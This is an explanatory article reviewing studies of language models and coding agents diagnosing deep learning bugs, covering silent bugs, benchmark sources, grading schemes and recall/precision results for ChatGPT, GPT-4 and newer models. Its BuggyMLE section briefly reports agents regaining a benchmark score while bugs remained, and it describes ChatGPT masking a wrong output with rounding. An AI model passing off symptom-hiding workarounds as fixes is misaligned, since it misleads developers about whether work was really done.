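# How well language models locate and repair deep learning bugs

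## What deep learning bugs are and what it means to find their cause

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called weights. A program tunes the weights on examples until the function can do a task such as naming the object in a photograph. A deep learning bug is a mistake in the code, data handling or settings that define and train such a network. Many of these bugs produce no error message. The program finishes and produces a model, but the model performs worse than it should or only appears to perform well. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can debug these programs. In early tests, they pasted code into a prompt. In later ones, they gave a whole project to a coding agent, which is a language model that can read files,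 edit them and run commands over many steps. The meaning of a score in these tests depends on where the bugs came from and what the graders accepted as a right answer.

### How a training program works

A deep learning program might, for example, sort small images into ten classes. It loads labeled images and holds some of them out of training. The model, a neural network, takes an image's pixel values and returns ten probabilities that add up to one. A loss function expresses the gap between those probabilities and the correct label as a single number. The program then calculates how the loss would change with each of the network's weights and adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, as *Evaluating the Impact of Loss Function Variation in Deep Learning for Classification* (Dräger and Dunkelau, 2022) describes. The optimizer is the rule for making those adjustments,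 the learning rate sets their size, and one pass through the training images is an epoch. Finally, the program measures accuracy on the held-out images.

Each of these pieces can contain a mistake that is legal code. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues), a study of errors that practitioners ran into, describes a program that resized its images to 1024 pixels a side when the developer wanted 224, and another that created the optimizer before changing the model, so the optimizer kept updating the wrong weights. *A study on Prompt Design, Advantages and Limitations of ChatGPT* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) discusses a network for data along a straight line. The network's last step was a sigmoid, a function that only returns values between 0 and 1, so all its predictions stayed in that range.

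Python and the deep learning libraries check that a function exists and that the arrays passed to it have compatible shapes. They do not check whether the calculation suits the task, because the code does not specify the task. There is also no known correct output to compare with, so an accuracy of 71% may point to a bug or to a hard problem. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) add in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* that training involves chance, so the same program can give a different result the next time it runs.

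### Crashes and silent bugs

Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022), in *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems*, list the symptoms of such bugs: crashes, hangs, corrupted data, exhausted memory, incorrect behaviour and poor performance. A crash makes it obvious that something is wrong, and the error message usually points to a line. A silent bug raises no error, so the only sign of it is worse or misleading results. *Leveraging Data Characteristics for Bug Localization in Deep Learning Programs* (2024) cites earlier studies that found silent bugs more common than crashes in deep learning programs, at over 60%.

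The symptom of a deep learning bug is a poor guide to its cause. In *Investigating and Detecting Silent Bugs in PyTorch Programs*, Hong, Sun and colleagues selected 365 silent bugs from 14,523 posts on the forum of PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library. About 80% of the bugs led to abnormal outputs, such as a loss that would not fall or a model that always predicted the same class. Symptoms and causes did not correspond one to one. A stalled loss, for example, might come from the data, the model, the optimizer or several other places.

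Sometimes even the usual symptoms are missing. Jiang and colleagues describe a bug in the training of BLOOM-176B, a large language model trained on 384 graphics processors for three and a half months. The optimizer applied gradient clipping, a cap on the size of each weight update, to certain layers on the first processor only, so copies of those layers that should have stayed identical diverged. Loss and accuracy looked normal throughout, and the developers noticed the bug after ten days, while investigating a different error.

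### A classifier with the wrong loss

Suppose the developer of the ten-class program chose mean absolute error as the loss instead of the usual cross-entropy. Let *p* be the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Cross-entropy is −log *p*. Mean absolute error adds up the gaps between the ten probabilities and their ideal values, which comes to 2 − 2*p* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018, *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*). Both fall to zero as *p* approaches one, so both look like sensible measures of error.

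Cross-entropy and mean absolute error differ in how strongly they correct mistakes. An untrained network spreads its probability roughly evenly, so *p* starts near 0.1, where cross-entropy is 2.30 and mean absolute error is 1.80. If the network becomes confidently wrong about an image and *p* drops to 0.001, cross-entropy rises to 6.91, while mean absolute error rises only to 2.00. The gradient, which is used to update the weights, has a factor of 1/*p* under cross-entropy but not under mean absolute error. This factor gives more influence to the images that the network gets most wrong. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) notes the effect with 100 classes, where *p* starts at about 0.01 and mean absolute error gives little signal for correcting a mistake.

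Dräger and Dunkelau trained networks with both losses for 100 epochs and averaged the test accuracy over six runs. Their results on three standard sets of images, each with ten classes, were:

| Images | Mean absolute error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.30% | 98.99% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 82.04% | 88.60% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 10.00% | 78.13% |

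Ten per cent is what blind guessing achieves, and on CIFAR-10 the networks trained with mean absolute error predicted one class for everything.

A developer who sees accuracy stall like this will probably adjust the learning rate first. Dräger and Dunkelau had already tuned it separately for each loss, trying 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) in short runs of 20 epochs, and the CIFAR-10 network still failed. Another obvious remedy is to train for longer. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network with mean absolute error for 2,000 epochs, and its accuracy peaked at 38.29%. With cross-entropy, the same kind of network reached 39.92% after seven epochs. Training longer can therefore raise accuracy substantially without correcting the mistake, which makes it a symptom fix. The root cause is the specific mistake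 that produces the failure and whose correction removes it. Here, it is the one line of code that selects the loss.

This example also shows three separate debugging tasks. Detection is saying that the program has a bug. Localization is saying what the bug is and where, in this case the wrong loss function. Repair is changing the code, here to use cross-entropy. Cao and colleagues scored the three separately, and they counted a detection as correct whenever the model said there was a bug, whatever reason it gave. All their programs were buggy, so a model that always answered "yes" would have had a perfect detection score.

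Whether mean absolute error is a bug depends on what the developer wanted, so a debugger has to work out the program's purpose before it can call this line wrong. On handwritten digits, mean absolute error did slightly better than cross-entropy. It also copes better with wrong labels in the training data, which is why researchers keep working on it. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) still presents the choice between the two losses as a trade-off between robustness and ease of training. The same mistake can also produce different symptoms. In Zhang and Sabuncu's own test on CIFAR-10, with a different network, mean absolute error led to slow training and somewhat lower accuracy rather than total failure.

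### A bug that makes the score better

Now suppose the loss is fine, but a mistake in the data code has copied 300 of the 1,000 test images into the training set. The network gets 98% of those 300 right because it has fitted them, but only 80% of the 700 it has never seen. The program reports the average, 85.4%, and the developer takes it as a good result.

The correct repair removes the copies from the training set. The reported accuracy then falls to about 80%, which was the accuracy on new images all along. A larger network might memorize the copies more thoroughly and raise the reported accuracy without fixing the leak, so anyone comparing the two changes by that score would choose the wrong one.

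A real improvement in score can still lead a developer to misdiagnose a bug. Hong and colleagues give the example of a missing call to `zero_grad()`, the PyTorch function that clears old gradients before the next step. Without it, gradients accumulate and distort training. If the developer cleans up the dataset, results may improve, and the developer may naturally conclude that the dataset was the problem.

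The visible score can also stay the same while the program is badly broken. Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, a benchmark of bugs planted in machine learning projects, describe an off-by-one error in label numbering. The validation score, which the agent could see, stayed at 0.953, while the score on the hidden test data fell to 0.017. They use "silent" only for bugs that leave the validation score intact, a narrower meaning than usual.

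### Recall and precision

A program can have several faults at once, and a debugger can report several possible faults. Suppose a program has three faults: the wrong loss function, a learning rate that is far too high, and unscaled pixel values. A tool reports four: the wrong loss function, the learning rate, too few layers, and a bad batch size (the number of images per training step). It found two of the three actual faults, so its recall is 0.67. Two of its four reports were correct, so its precision is 0.50.

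It is easy to inflate either recall or precision alone. If a program has three faults, a tool that lists twenty common mistakes for every program might catch all three, for a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.15. In the comparison in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024), UMLAUT, an older rule-based debugging tool, had the best recall for faults in activation functions (the simple non-linear steps between layers) because it reported such a fault for every program tested. Language models are prone to a similar problem because they tend to answer with lists. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4 gave five to ten possible causes per answer. If a program has one fault and the list has ten different entries, precision cannot exceed 0.1, even when the list includes the right answer.

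### Where the test bugs come from

Many tests use collected bugs, which are real mistakes that developers described in a forum post or fixed in a public repository. These bugs take a lot of work to gather. Morovati and colleagues could reproduce only about 5.3% of the GitHub bugs they reviewed and 3.3% of those from Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, often because data or the right library versions were missing. A public post may also be in a language model's training data, along with the fix.

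Seeded bugs are bugs that a person, a rule or a language model plants in working code. The experimenter can compare the buggy program with the original and make as many cases as the budget allows, but a planted bug may not resemble the mistakes people make.

A smaller group of tests uses failures in working systems, such as the BLOOM case. Developers made these mistakes too, but the fault may lie well outside the training script. Of the 88 silent errors that Jiang and colleagues studied, 32% came from the user's own code and 32% from the deep learning framework. The rest came from mathematical routines, hardware, compilers and other parts. These tests take their correct answers from the engineers' own investigations, so the answers are only as reliable as those investigations.

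### Four ways to grade an answer

The most direct way to judge an answer is to compare it with a labelled fault. Cao and colleagues accepted a localization if it named the fault marked in their benchmark, and a repair if it changed the code in the same way as the labelled fix. Where that fix raised the number of epochs from 1 to 50, a change to 20 also passed because the direction was right. But a program may have more than one good fix. Kim and colleagues searched for alternatives by changing one setting at a time and training each variant ten times. For one forum program, they found 13 other fixes that scored higher than the known one, all of which a strict match would reject. However, their search judged variants by performance, so some of these fixes may compensate for the original mistake without correcting it.

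Another method is to measure how much of the lost score a repair restores, without judging the explanation. Wu and colleagues define recovery as the repaired program's score divided by the clean program's score, or the inverse when a lower score is better. If the clean program scores 0.80, the buggy one 0.60 and the repaired one 0.75, recovery is 0.94. Because leaving the bug alone would already give a recovery of 0.75, they also report progress, the share of the lost score that the repair restores. Here that is 0.15 out of 0.20, or 75%. Neither figure shows whether a repair fixed the cause or only a symptom. With the leaked images above, an agent that did nothing would have a recovery of 1.07. BuggyMLE largely avoids this problem by including only bugs that crash the program or clearly lower the graded score, so it leaves out bugs whose only effect is to raise the score.

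Graders can also inspect each bug site. In BuggyMLE, a full repair needs a recovery of at least 0.99, and the program must still run the modules in which the bugs were planted, so that an agent cannot bypass them. A language model then compares every bug site with the known change and rejects workarounds that hide the symptom. This is the strictest of the tests, and the strictness matters because some agents regained the score on most projects with bugs still in the code. The test requires a complete record of the bugs, which is much easier to get when the experimenter planted them, and it relies on the inspecting model's judgement.

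When a large system fails, rerunning the training may not be feasible, so an evaluation can instead ask for a written diagnosis and compare it with the known cause. Kim and colleagues did something close to this with GPT-4. One researcher read each free-text answer and assigned it to a type of fault by hand. A written diagnosis can get credit for the right cause without a working patch, and it can cover faults that no edit to the training script would fix. But a grader has to decide whether "the optimizer settings look unstable" counts as finding a bug in gradient clipping, and a lenient grader will give higher scores than a strict one.

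## Tests on bugs that developers posted online

When a network trains badly, its developer may post the code and the symptom on Stack Overflow, where the accepted answer, if there is one, gives a fix. Researchers can turn such a post into a test by giving a tool the code without the answer. In early 2023, Cao and colleagues tested ChatGPT this way on 34 programs. Researchers have since tested newer models on other collections of real bugs, though often on crashes rather than silent bugs.

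### How researchers collect real bugs

Cao and colleagues took their programs from the DeepFD collection, which some of them had published a year earlier along with a debugging tool of the same name. It contains 58 buggy deep learning programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub and lists each program's faults, such as a poor learning rate, missing data preprocessing or an unsuitable network structure. The GitHub programs were too long for the model's input limit, so they used only the 34 from Stack Overflow. These have 72 listed faults in total. Fifteen of the programs have a single fault, and one has five.

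The programs in the collection are short, averaging 46 lines, but that is at least twice the length of the textbook exercises, such as sorting a list, in earlier tests of ChatGPT's debugging. The developers typically complained of low accuracy, a huge loss, meaningless outputs or slow training, so this is largely a test of silent bugs. Kim and colleagues later tested GPT-4 on the part of the collection they could reproduce.

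Morovati and colleagues collected 100 bugs in programs that use TensorFlow or Keras, two deep learning libraries, in a dataset called defect4ML. Of these, 62 come from GitHub and 38 from Stack Overflow. For each bug, the dataset gives the buggy and fixed code, the file and line at fault, the root cause and a link to the original report. Reproducibility was the main requirement, and the dataset also lists the Python version, libraries and data needed to reproduce each bug.

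Few posts meet this standard. In one search, Morovati and colleagues examined 750 of the highest-scoring Stack Overflow questions about the two libraries, all with accepted answers, and obtained ten usable bugs. They rejected conceptual questions, ordinary programming mistakes and posts without the full script. Where a post did not describe its data, they tried a standard dataset and kept the bug only if the same cause or symptom appeared. The remaining bugs tend to be self-contained and have an agreed answer. A bug that depends on a company's private data is unlikely to be included. defect4ML also excludes PyTorch programs and faults in the libraries themselves.

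A new repair can be hard to check even when the bug is reproducible. Only 13.3% of the GitHub bugs in defect4ML come with a test that can confirm the fix, and none of the Stack Overflow posts that Morovati and colleagues reviewed had one. The recorded fix may also include unrelated edits, which a tester has to remove first. defect4ML mixes crashes with silent bugs, so a single score for all 100 bugs would be hard to interpret.

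### ChatGPT on 34 Stack Overflow programs

Cao and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. In their basic prompt, they gave the model a program's code and asked it to say whether the program was buggy and, if so, to repair it. Because the answers varied, they submitted each program five times, always in a new conversation. They then repeated the experiment with an enhanced prompt that explained what the program was for.

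For comparison, they used two older tools that run the program and monitor its training. DeepFD records how the loss, gradients and accuracy change and matches the pattern to known types of fault, but it does not attempt repairs. AutoTrainer looks for five training problems, such as slow convergence, and applies preset remedies until the problem disappears. ChatGPT had only the text of the program. The results were:

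| | Programs detected as buggy (of 34) | Faults localized (of 72) | Faults repaired (of 72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, basic prompt | 27 | 23 | 16 |
| ChatGPT, enhanced prompt | 34 | 50 | 43 |
| DeepFD | 34 | 29 | – |
| AutoTrainer | 8 | 7 | 7 |

ChatGPT repaired every fault in six of the 34 programs with the basic prompt and in 16 with the enhanced prompt. AutoTrainer completely repaired two.

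### Style advice instead of faults

The 27 detections with the basic prompt include 11 programs in which ChatGPT reported a problem in most of the five runs but never named a listed fault. Cao and colleagues found that it mostly pointed out outdated library calls or poor style there, such as vague variable names and missing comments.

This happened because the basic prompt gave no goal for the repair, and a short script may not reveal one. A model can recognize an outdated call from the code alone, but not an unsuitable loss function. For four of the seven programs that ChatGPT failed to flag, some of its answers included requests for more information, such as the purpose of the code and the data it used.

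The network for data along a straight line had a sigmoid that kept every prediction between 0 and 1. Given only the code, ChatGPT answered that the program seemed correct and suggested deleting commented-out lines, adding explanatory comments and printing the final loss and accuracy. None of the five basic runs located the fault, yet the results list five successful detections out of five for this program. With the enhanced prompt, all five runs located the fault.

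A wrong guess about a program's purpose can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. ChatGPT assumed that another program, a classifier, was meant for regression (predicting a number), so it wrongly reported the output layer's activation function as a fault. None of the basic runs found either of the program's two real faults, but every run with the enhanced prompt found both.

Some false reports came from gaps in ChatGPT's knowledge of the libraries. One program called the training function with `nb_epoch`, the old name for the Keras setting `epochs`. ChatGPT claimed that the program never called the function and offered to add the call. It did not name the program's actual fault with either prompt, but this program also counts as detected in all five runs.

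### What the enhanced prompt added

Cao and colleagues read the original questions to decide what to tell the model. Of the 34 posts, 33 described a symptom, 26 the task and 24 the dataset. Their enhanced prompt puts these facts into two short sentences before the code. For example, they might tell the model that the code is for a classification problem with the Iris dataset (a standard set of flower measurements) and ask for a repair that improves the accuracy. They left out any of these facts that a post did not mention.

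Developers know these things about their own programs, so it is reasonable to include them in the enhanced prompt. But the enhanced prompt also requests a repair instead of asking whether there is a bug, as the basic prompt does. Any model that complies has in effect reported a bug, so the rise from 27 to 34 detections is weak evidence that ChatGPT became better at recognizing buggy programs.

The gains in localization and repair are more convincing, because an answer had to match a listed fault. They also fit Cao and colleagues' observation that style suggestions became less common once the prompt stated a goal. But the information did not help with every program. In four programs, ChatGPT named none of the listed faults in any of its ten runs, five with each prompt.

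### How the scoring affects the results

Cao and colleagues scored detection by the majority of the five runs, but scored localization and repair by the best run for each program. The difference matters for a program with four faults that trains a network to compute XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With the basic prompt, the five runs found four, none, none, none and three of the faults, so the program contributed four to the total.

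Because Cao and colleagues published the count for every run, it is possible to work out the average:

| | Best of five runs | Average run |
|---|---|---|
| Localized, basic prompt | 23 | 14 |
| Localized, enhanced prompt | 50 | 44 |
| Repaired, basic prompt | 16 | about 10 |
| Repaired, enhanced prompt | 43 | about 35 |

A developer who asks ChatGPT once should expect a result closer to the average than to the best-of-five score. One who asks five times still has to work out which answer is best, whereas the researchers could check the answers against the list of faults. With the basic prompt, the best-of-five score was nearly as high as DeepFD's 29 faults, but an average run located only about half as many as DeepFD. With the enhanced prompt, ChatGPT's average was still well above DeepFD's total, although DeepFD received no description of the task. The enhanced prompt roughly tripled the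 number of faults located in an average run but only doubled the best-of-five score.

A change to the number of epochs counted as a repair if it was in the right direction. As worded, this rule would accept an increase from one epoch to two even if the network needed fifty. The 43 repairs were counted because they matched an answer key. Scoring did not involve training the repaired programs, so some repairs may not have restored the network's performance.

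The biggest weakness is that Cao and colleagues tested only buggy programs. The perfect detection scores of DeepFD and the enhanced prompt therefore mean little, and the results don't show how often ChatGPT would raise a false alarm about working code. Cao and colleagues also didn't count the wrong faults that ChatGPT reported, so its precision is unknown. The posts were public before the model was trained, so its training data may include some of the answers.

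### Telling ChatGPT where the faults are

After the enhanced prompt, 18 programs still had faults. For each one, Cao and colleagues continued the conversation by telling ChatGPT that its repair was wrong and listing the locations of the faults. If some faults remained, they named those in a second message. The first message led to 15 new repairs but undid three earlier ones, which raised the total number of repaired faults from 43 to 55. The second led to four new repairs and undid one, which raised the total to 58.

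The locations came from the answer key, so these extra repairs don't measure ChatGPT's ability to find faults. A developer could give the same hints only after finding the fault some other way. Even with the hints, ChatGPT failed to repair 14 of the 72 faults, so locating them was not the only obstacle.

Sometimes ChatGPT did not use the hint. In one case, the hint listed the activation function and the optimizer as possible faults, but ChatGPT answered that the problem was the number of units in the output layer. In another, ChatGPT rejected the hint and left the loss and activation functions unchanged because it treated the task as a multi-label problem, in which one example can belong to several classes at once. Cao and colleagues regard the task as a choice between two classes. The program generated its data with `make_multilabel_classification`, a scikit-learn function, and set the number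 of classes to two. The function's name supports ChatGPT's interpretation, so the answer key may be open to dispute here.

Cao and colleagues also tried giving ChatGPT a specific wrong prediction from the XOR program. With location hints, ChatGPT had repaired three of the program's four faults, but the trained network still returned 0.999998 for the inputs 1 and 1, where the correct output is 0. Told of this error, ChatGPT added a step that rounded the output. This changed 0.999998 to 1, which is still wrong, and left the faulty code in place. This is only one case, but it illustrates the difficulty of working back from a wrong prediction to its cause. A wrong output in an ordinary program can often be traced to the line that computed it, but this one came from weights that the whole training process had shaped.

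### Newer models on notebook crashes

Later work has tested much newer models on crashes in notebooks. A notebook is a document of code blocks, called cells, that the user can run in any order while the variables stay in memory. For *JunoBench*, Wang, Nilsson and colleagues (2025) collected 111 crashes from public notebooks on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, and excluded silent bugs. Only 30 of the crashes involve TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch. Most of the others involve general data and plotting libraries, and 20 come from running cells in the wrong order.

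One example is a notebook that used cross-entropy loss. Its version of PyTorch required each label to be a class number, but the program supplied a row of zeros with a one in the position of the correct class. PyTorch stopped with an error that described the mismatch, and the fix was to convert the labels. A developer who mistakenly chooses mean absolute error as the loss function gets no such message.

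JunoBench pairs every crash with a fixed version of the notebook. Wang and colleagues wrote the fixes themselves, with as few edits as possible, and ran both versions to confirm that only the original crashed. An earlier study had labelled the root causes of 74 of these crashes without running the notebooks, and after rerunning them, they corrected seven of the labels. A collection whose bugs nobody has rerun may well contain similar mistakes.

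*CRANE-LLM* (Wang, Hernández López and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 Coder on all 222 notebooks. Half of these are fixed versions that work, which makes it possible to measure false alarms. Each model saw the cells that had already run and the one due to run next, and had to predict whether the next cell would crash and why. The models had no error message to read because that cell had not run. In a second condition, they also received a summary of runtime information about relevant objects in memory, such as the shape of an array or the number of classes in a dataset.

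The researchers asked each question five times and used the majority answer. One of them compared every explanation of a correctly predicted crash with the known cause. Another independently checked a large sample, and their judgments agreed closely. They counted partly correct explanations as wrong. Each pair of figures in the table below shows the result with code alone, then with runtime information. The false-alarm rates were calculated from the researchers' published precision and recall.

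| Model | Crashes predicted | Crashes predicted and correctly explained | False alarms on working notebooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% → 79% | 57% → 71% | 19% → 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81% → 89% | 62% → 73% | 46% → 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 64% → 67% | 50% → 56% | 24% → 11% |

Gemini predicted the most crashes, so it would have come first in a test of only buggy programs. But when given only the code, it also wrongly predicted crashes in 51 of the 111 working notebooks. With the working notebooks included, it was right in 68% of cases, the lowest of the three models, compared with 76% for GPT-5.

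From the code alone, GPT-5 correctly predicted 79 crashes but gave a wrong or only partly right explanation for 16 of them. Runtime information helped more with explanations than with predictions. All three models improved by a statistically significant amount when the answer had to include the right cause, but only Qwen did on prediction alone.

The extra information helped because, as with the Stack Overflow programs, the code did not contain everything the models needed. One notebook defined a network with five outputs, but the image data had only two classes. The number of classes depended on files the program loaded, so it did not appear in the code. With the runtime summary, GPT-5 identified the mismatch and predicted the crash. Wang and colleagues also tried adding library documentation, which made the input 74% longer on average but did not improve any model's predictions.

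These results are weaker evidence about silent bugs. In the example above, a summary of memory shows two facts about the program that contradict each other. A learning rate that is too high produces no such contradiction, so a model has to judge how training will go. The scores also cover all 111 crashes, most of which do not involve a deep learning library. Runtime information helped all three models predict and explain more of the PyTorch crashes, but the results for TensorFlow and Keras were mixed. The experiment did not test repairs.

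### Reproducing a reported bug

Developers usually need to reproduce a reported bug before they can fix it. This can take a lot of work for deep learning bugs, as *defect4ML*'s low yield suggests. In *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs* (2024), researchers reproduced 148 such bugs by hand and identified ten kinds of edit that helped. Developers who received these edits as hints reproduced about 23% more bugs than those who did not, and took 24% less time.

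*RepGen* (2026) presents a tool that generates code to reproduce a reported bug and checks the result. The tool reproduced 85 (80%) of 106 real deep learning bugs from 16 GitHub projects. Without it, the best of 24 language model setups reproduced 60%. In a study with 27 developers, those who used the tool succeeded more often and needed 57% less time.

The 80% is not comparable with the localization scores above, because a reproduction succeeds when the reported problem appears again, even if nobody knows the cause. A reproduction gives a developer or coding agent something to run and a way to test possible fixes, which ChatGPT did not have in the 2023 experiment.

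## GPT-4 on planted and real faults in the same experiment

Cao and colleagues tested ChatGPT only on real bugs, so their results cannot show whether planted bugs would have been easier. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4 on both kinds, using the same prompt and scoring for thirteen programs with a planted fault and nine real programs from Stack Overflow. GPT-4 named the planted fault every time, but on the real programs it named 62% of the faults on average. This gap is more useful than the scores themselves, which are a poor guide to what current models can do because the study, though published in June 2025, tested models that are now old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo).

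### Thirteen planted faults and nine real programs

The planted faults came from DeepCrime, a tool that takes a working program and changes one thing before training, such as the loss function or the learning rate. The changes are based on a survey of real faults. DeepCrime comes with 850 altered programs, and Kim and colleagues kept those whose test results had worsened by a statistically significant amount. They left out faults in the training data, because the repair tools in their comparison only change the network and its settings. They also tried to remove faults that ruined the score, which would be too easy to repair, and faults that barely affected it, which would be too hard.

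This left 25 faults, which Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2023) had assembled to compare repair tools in *Repairing DNN Architecture*. One of the localization tools could not handle 12 of them, so the localization test used the other 13. The 13 faulty programs are three variants of a classifier for handwritten digits, three of a classifier for the CIFAR-10 photographs, and seven of a program that sorts Reuters news stories by topic. Each has a single fault, such as an unsuitable activation function in one layer or poor starting values for the weights.

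The nine real programs come from the DeepFD collection that Cao and colleagues used. Kim and colleagues compared each candidate with its original post, ran the buggy and fixed versions, and kept it only if the fix improved the score significantly. The nine programs have one to five faults each, 24 in total.

Such a low yield is common. *An empirical study of fault localisation techniques for deep neural networks* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of 490 faults from five public collections. Only 58 met the reviewers' four criteria for realism, one of which was that the code and fix match the original post, and only 18 of those behaved consistently when rerun. Jahangirova, a member of the team, argues in *Session 1 Opening Keynote* that such findings call for more rigorous evaluation.

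Kim and colleagues describe most real faults in existing collections as simplistic, with toy models and small or randomly generated data. They added planted faults partly to cover larger models and more types of fault. If only program size mattered, GPT-4 should have had less trouble with the real faults.

### Four older localization tools

Kim and colleagues compared GPT-4 with four tools built for this task. One of them, DeepFD, uses three simple classifiers to recognize faults in the optimizer, learning rate, loss function, number of epochs and activation function from 160 statistics about a training run. The classifiers learned from training runs of working programs in which up to five faults at a time had been planted. To diagnose a new program, DeepFD trains it 20 times.

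DeepDiagnosis monitors weights, gradients and other values during training. When they match a known symptom, such as gradients that shrink to almost nothing, it stops the run and suggests a likely fault. UMLAUT applies ten rules of thumb, some to the code and some to the training run. Neuralint turns the program into a graph and checks 23 rules without training the network, for example whether consecutive layers are compatible.

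The tools can only report the types of fault their creators anticipated. Humbatova and colleagues count 16 types in the tools' output and a larger version of the same benchmark, and each tool covers five to nine of them. None can report a bad batch size, which is a fault in four of the nine real programs. This limited range does not fully explain the tools' low scores. DeepFD could have reached a recall of about 0.81 on the real programs with its five types, but it achieved 0.30.

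GPT-4's answers were unrestricted. Its prompt contained the program, a description of the task, the name of the dataset if it was well known, and a general hint that such programs can have design mistakes or poor settings. GPT-4 did not run the program and took about 15 seconds on average, compared with more than four and a half minutes for DeepFD.

### What GPT-4 found and missed

Kim and colleagues ran GPT-4 ten times on each program and averaged the results. As before, recall is the share of true faults found, and precision is the share of reports that were correct.

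| | Recall, planted | Precision, planted | Recall, real | Precision, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Neuralint | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| UMLAUT | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

DeepFD did best of the older tools on real faults, with a recall of 0.30. The study's text attributes that recall to DeepDiagnosis, but the detailed results clearly show that it belongs to DeepFD. Humbatova and colleagues point out that DeepFD had an advantage, because its creators chose its five fault types for being common in the collection that supplied the real programs. The other tools did much worse than their creators' own tests would suggest. Neuralint, for example, had a recall of 70.5% and a precision of 100% in its creators' test on 34 faulty programs, according to *Fault Localization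 in Deep Learning-based Software*.

The scores overstate how well UMLAUT performed. For 20 of the 22 programs, it recommended softmax, a function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, for the final layer. In 73% of these cases, the layer already used softmax. Kim and colleagues removed these suggestions before calculating precision.

GPT-4 found every fault in three of the real programs, including one with three faults, but it rarely found the faults in two others, which the study labels D7 and D8. D7 predicts a number, and its only fault is the learning rate. GPT-4's recall there was 0.10, equivalent to finding the fault in one run out of ten. It typically suggested changing the layers, the number of epochs or the batch size. In one run, it repeated the same suggestions until it reached the output limit after 191 answers. In D8, the optimizer and the learning rate are both wrong,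 and GPT-4's recall was 0.20. It listed the activation function, the loss function, the data preprocessing, the number of layers and the lack of validation data as faults.

Much of the gap comes from bad learning rates and optimizers that GPT-4 missed in the real programs. Kim and colleagues published one list of GPT-4's diagnoses for each program. These lists include all three planted faults of this kind but only one of the seven real ones.

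One possible reason is that the planted faults replaced sensible values in standard programs. GPT-4 may be able to recognize a wrong learning rate in a digit classifier from the code, because many published digit classifiers use similar values. The right learning rate for an unusual program from a forum depends on its data and network, so GPT-4 would have had less to compare it with. The experiment did not test this explanation.

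The real programs also had more faults, 2.7 on average instead of one. Kim and colleagues think this may be why GPT-4's answers on them varied more from run to run. But the number of faults can't explain every result, since GPT-4 found all three faults in one program and almost always missed the only fault in D7. The answer keys also differ, because a planted fault is known exactly, while the faults listed for a forum program are those that somebody pointed out in an answer. There were only nine real programs, so each makes up a ninth of the average. Without D7 and D8, recall on the real faults would have been 0.75.

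GPT-4's precision was slightly higher on the real programs, but its answers there were not necessarily better, because a suggestion is more likely to be right when a program has several faults. A fault type picked at random from the 16 would be correct 6% of the time for a program with a planted fault and 17% of the time for a real program.

### How much a list of suggestions helps

GPT-4 answered with numbered lists that averaged 6.5 possible faults. Some entries were only general advice, and the number of fault types that Kim and colleagues could extract was 58% of the number of answers. Long lists like these can raise recall even when the model hasn't diagnosed the fault.

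A tool that named five of the 16 fault types at random would have an average recall of 0.31, because each true fault would have a 5 in 16 chance of being on its list. DeepFD, Neuralint and UMLAUT achieved the same recall on the planted faults with shorter lists. GPT-4's recall was 1.00, far higher than guessing would give. Guessing also does not explain GPT-4's gap between planted and real faults, because the expected recall from guessing is 0.31 whether a program has one fault or five.

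But GPT-4's lists followed a pattern. In the published lists, it suggested changing the number of epochs for 17 of the 22 programs. It found all five true faults of this type, but also made 12 false reports.

A tool could go further and give the same list of common faults for every program. If it always named the five types that DeepFD covers, without looking at the code, the published fault lists imply these scores:

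| | Recall, planted | Precision, planted | Recall, real | Precision, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Same five fault types every time | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

On the real programs, the fixed list has higher recall than GPT-4 and the same precision. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, which was not told that the list's five fault types are common in this collection. The fixed list also includes "activation function" without naming a layer. Kim and colleagues gave DeepFD credit for such answers, but a stricter grader might not. Without that credit, the list's recall falls to 0.58 on the real programs and 0.38 on the planted ones.

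Even under the stricter rule, the fixed list comes close to GPT-4 on the real programs, so GPT-4's recall of 0.62 is weak evidence that it diagnosed those programs individually. On the planted faults, however, no fixed list of five comes near GPT-4's combination of recall and precision. For two of the three CIFAR-10 variants, GPT-4's published list has a single entry, which is correct.

Kim and colleagues summarized recall and precision in one number, called F₃:

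F₃ = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

This formula gives recall much more weight than precision, because the researchers considered finding faults more important than avoiding false reports. For one digit classifier, GPT-4 had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.28, which gives an F₃ of 0.79 even though nearly three quarters of the reported faults were wrong. That may be acceptable to a developer who can test a suggestion in a minute, but the wrong suggestions matter much more when each test takes a day of training.

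### Searching for other correct fixes

The scores so far assume that each program has one right answer. To allow for other good fixes, Kim and colleagues ran an automatic search:

1. Train the buggy program and measure its score.
2. Create variants that each differ from it in one setting. For example, a variant might have twice as many epochs, a tenth of the learning rate, a different loss function or one layer fewer.
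3. Train each variant ten times and average its score.
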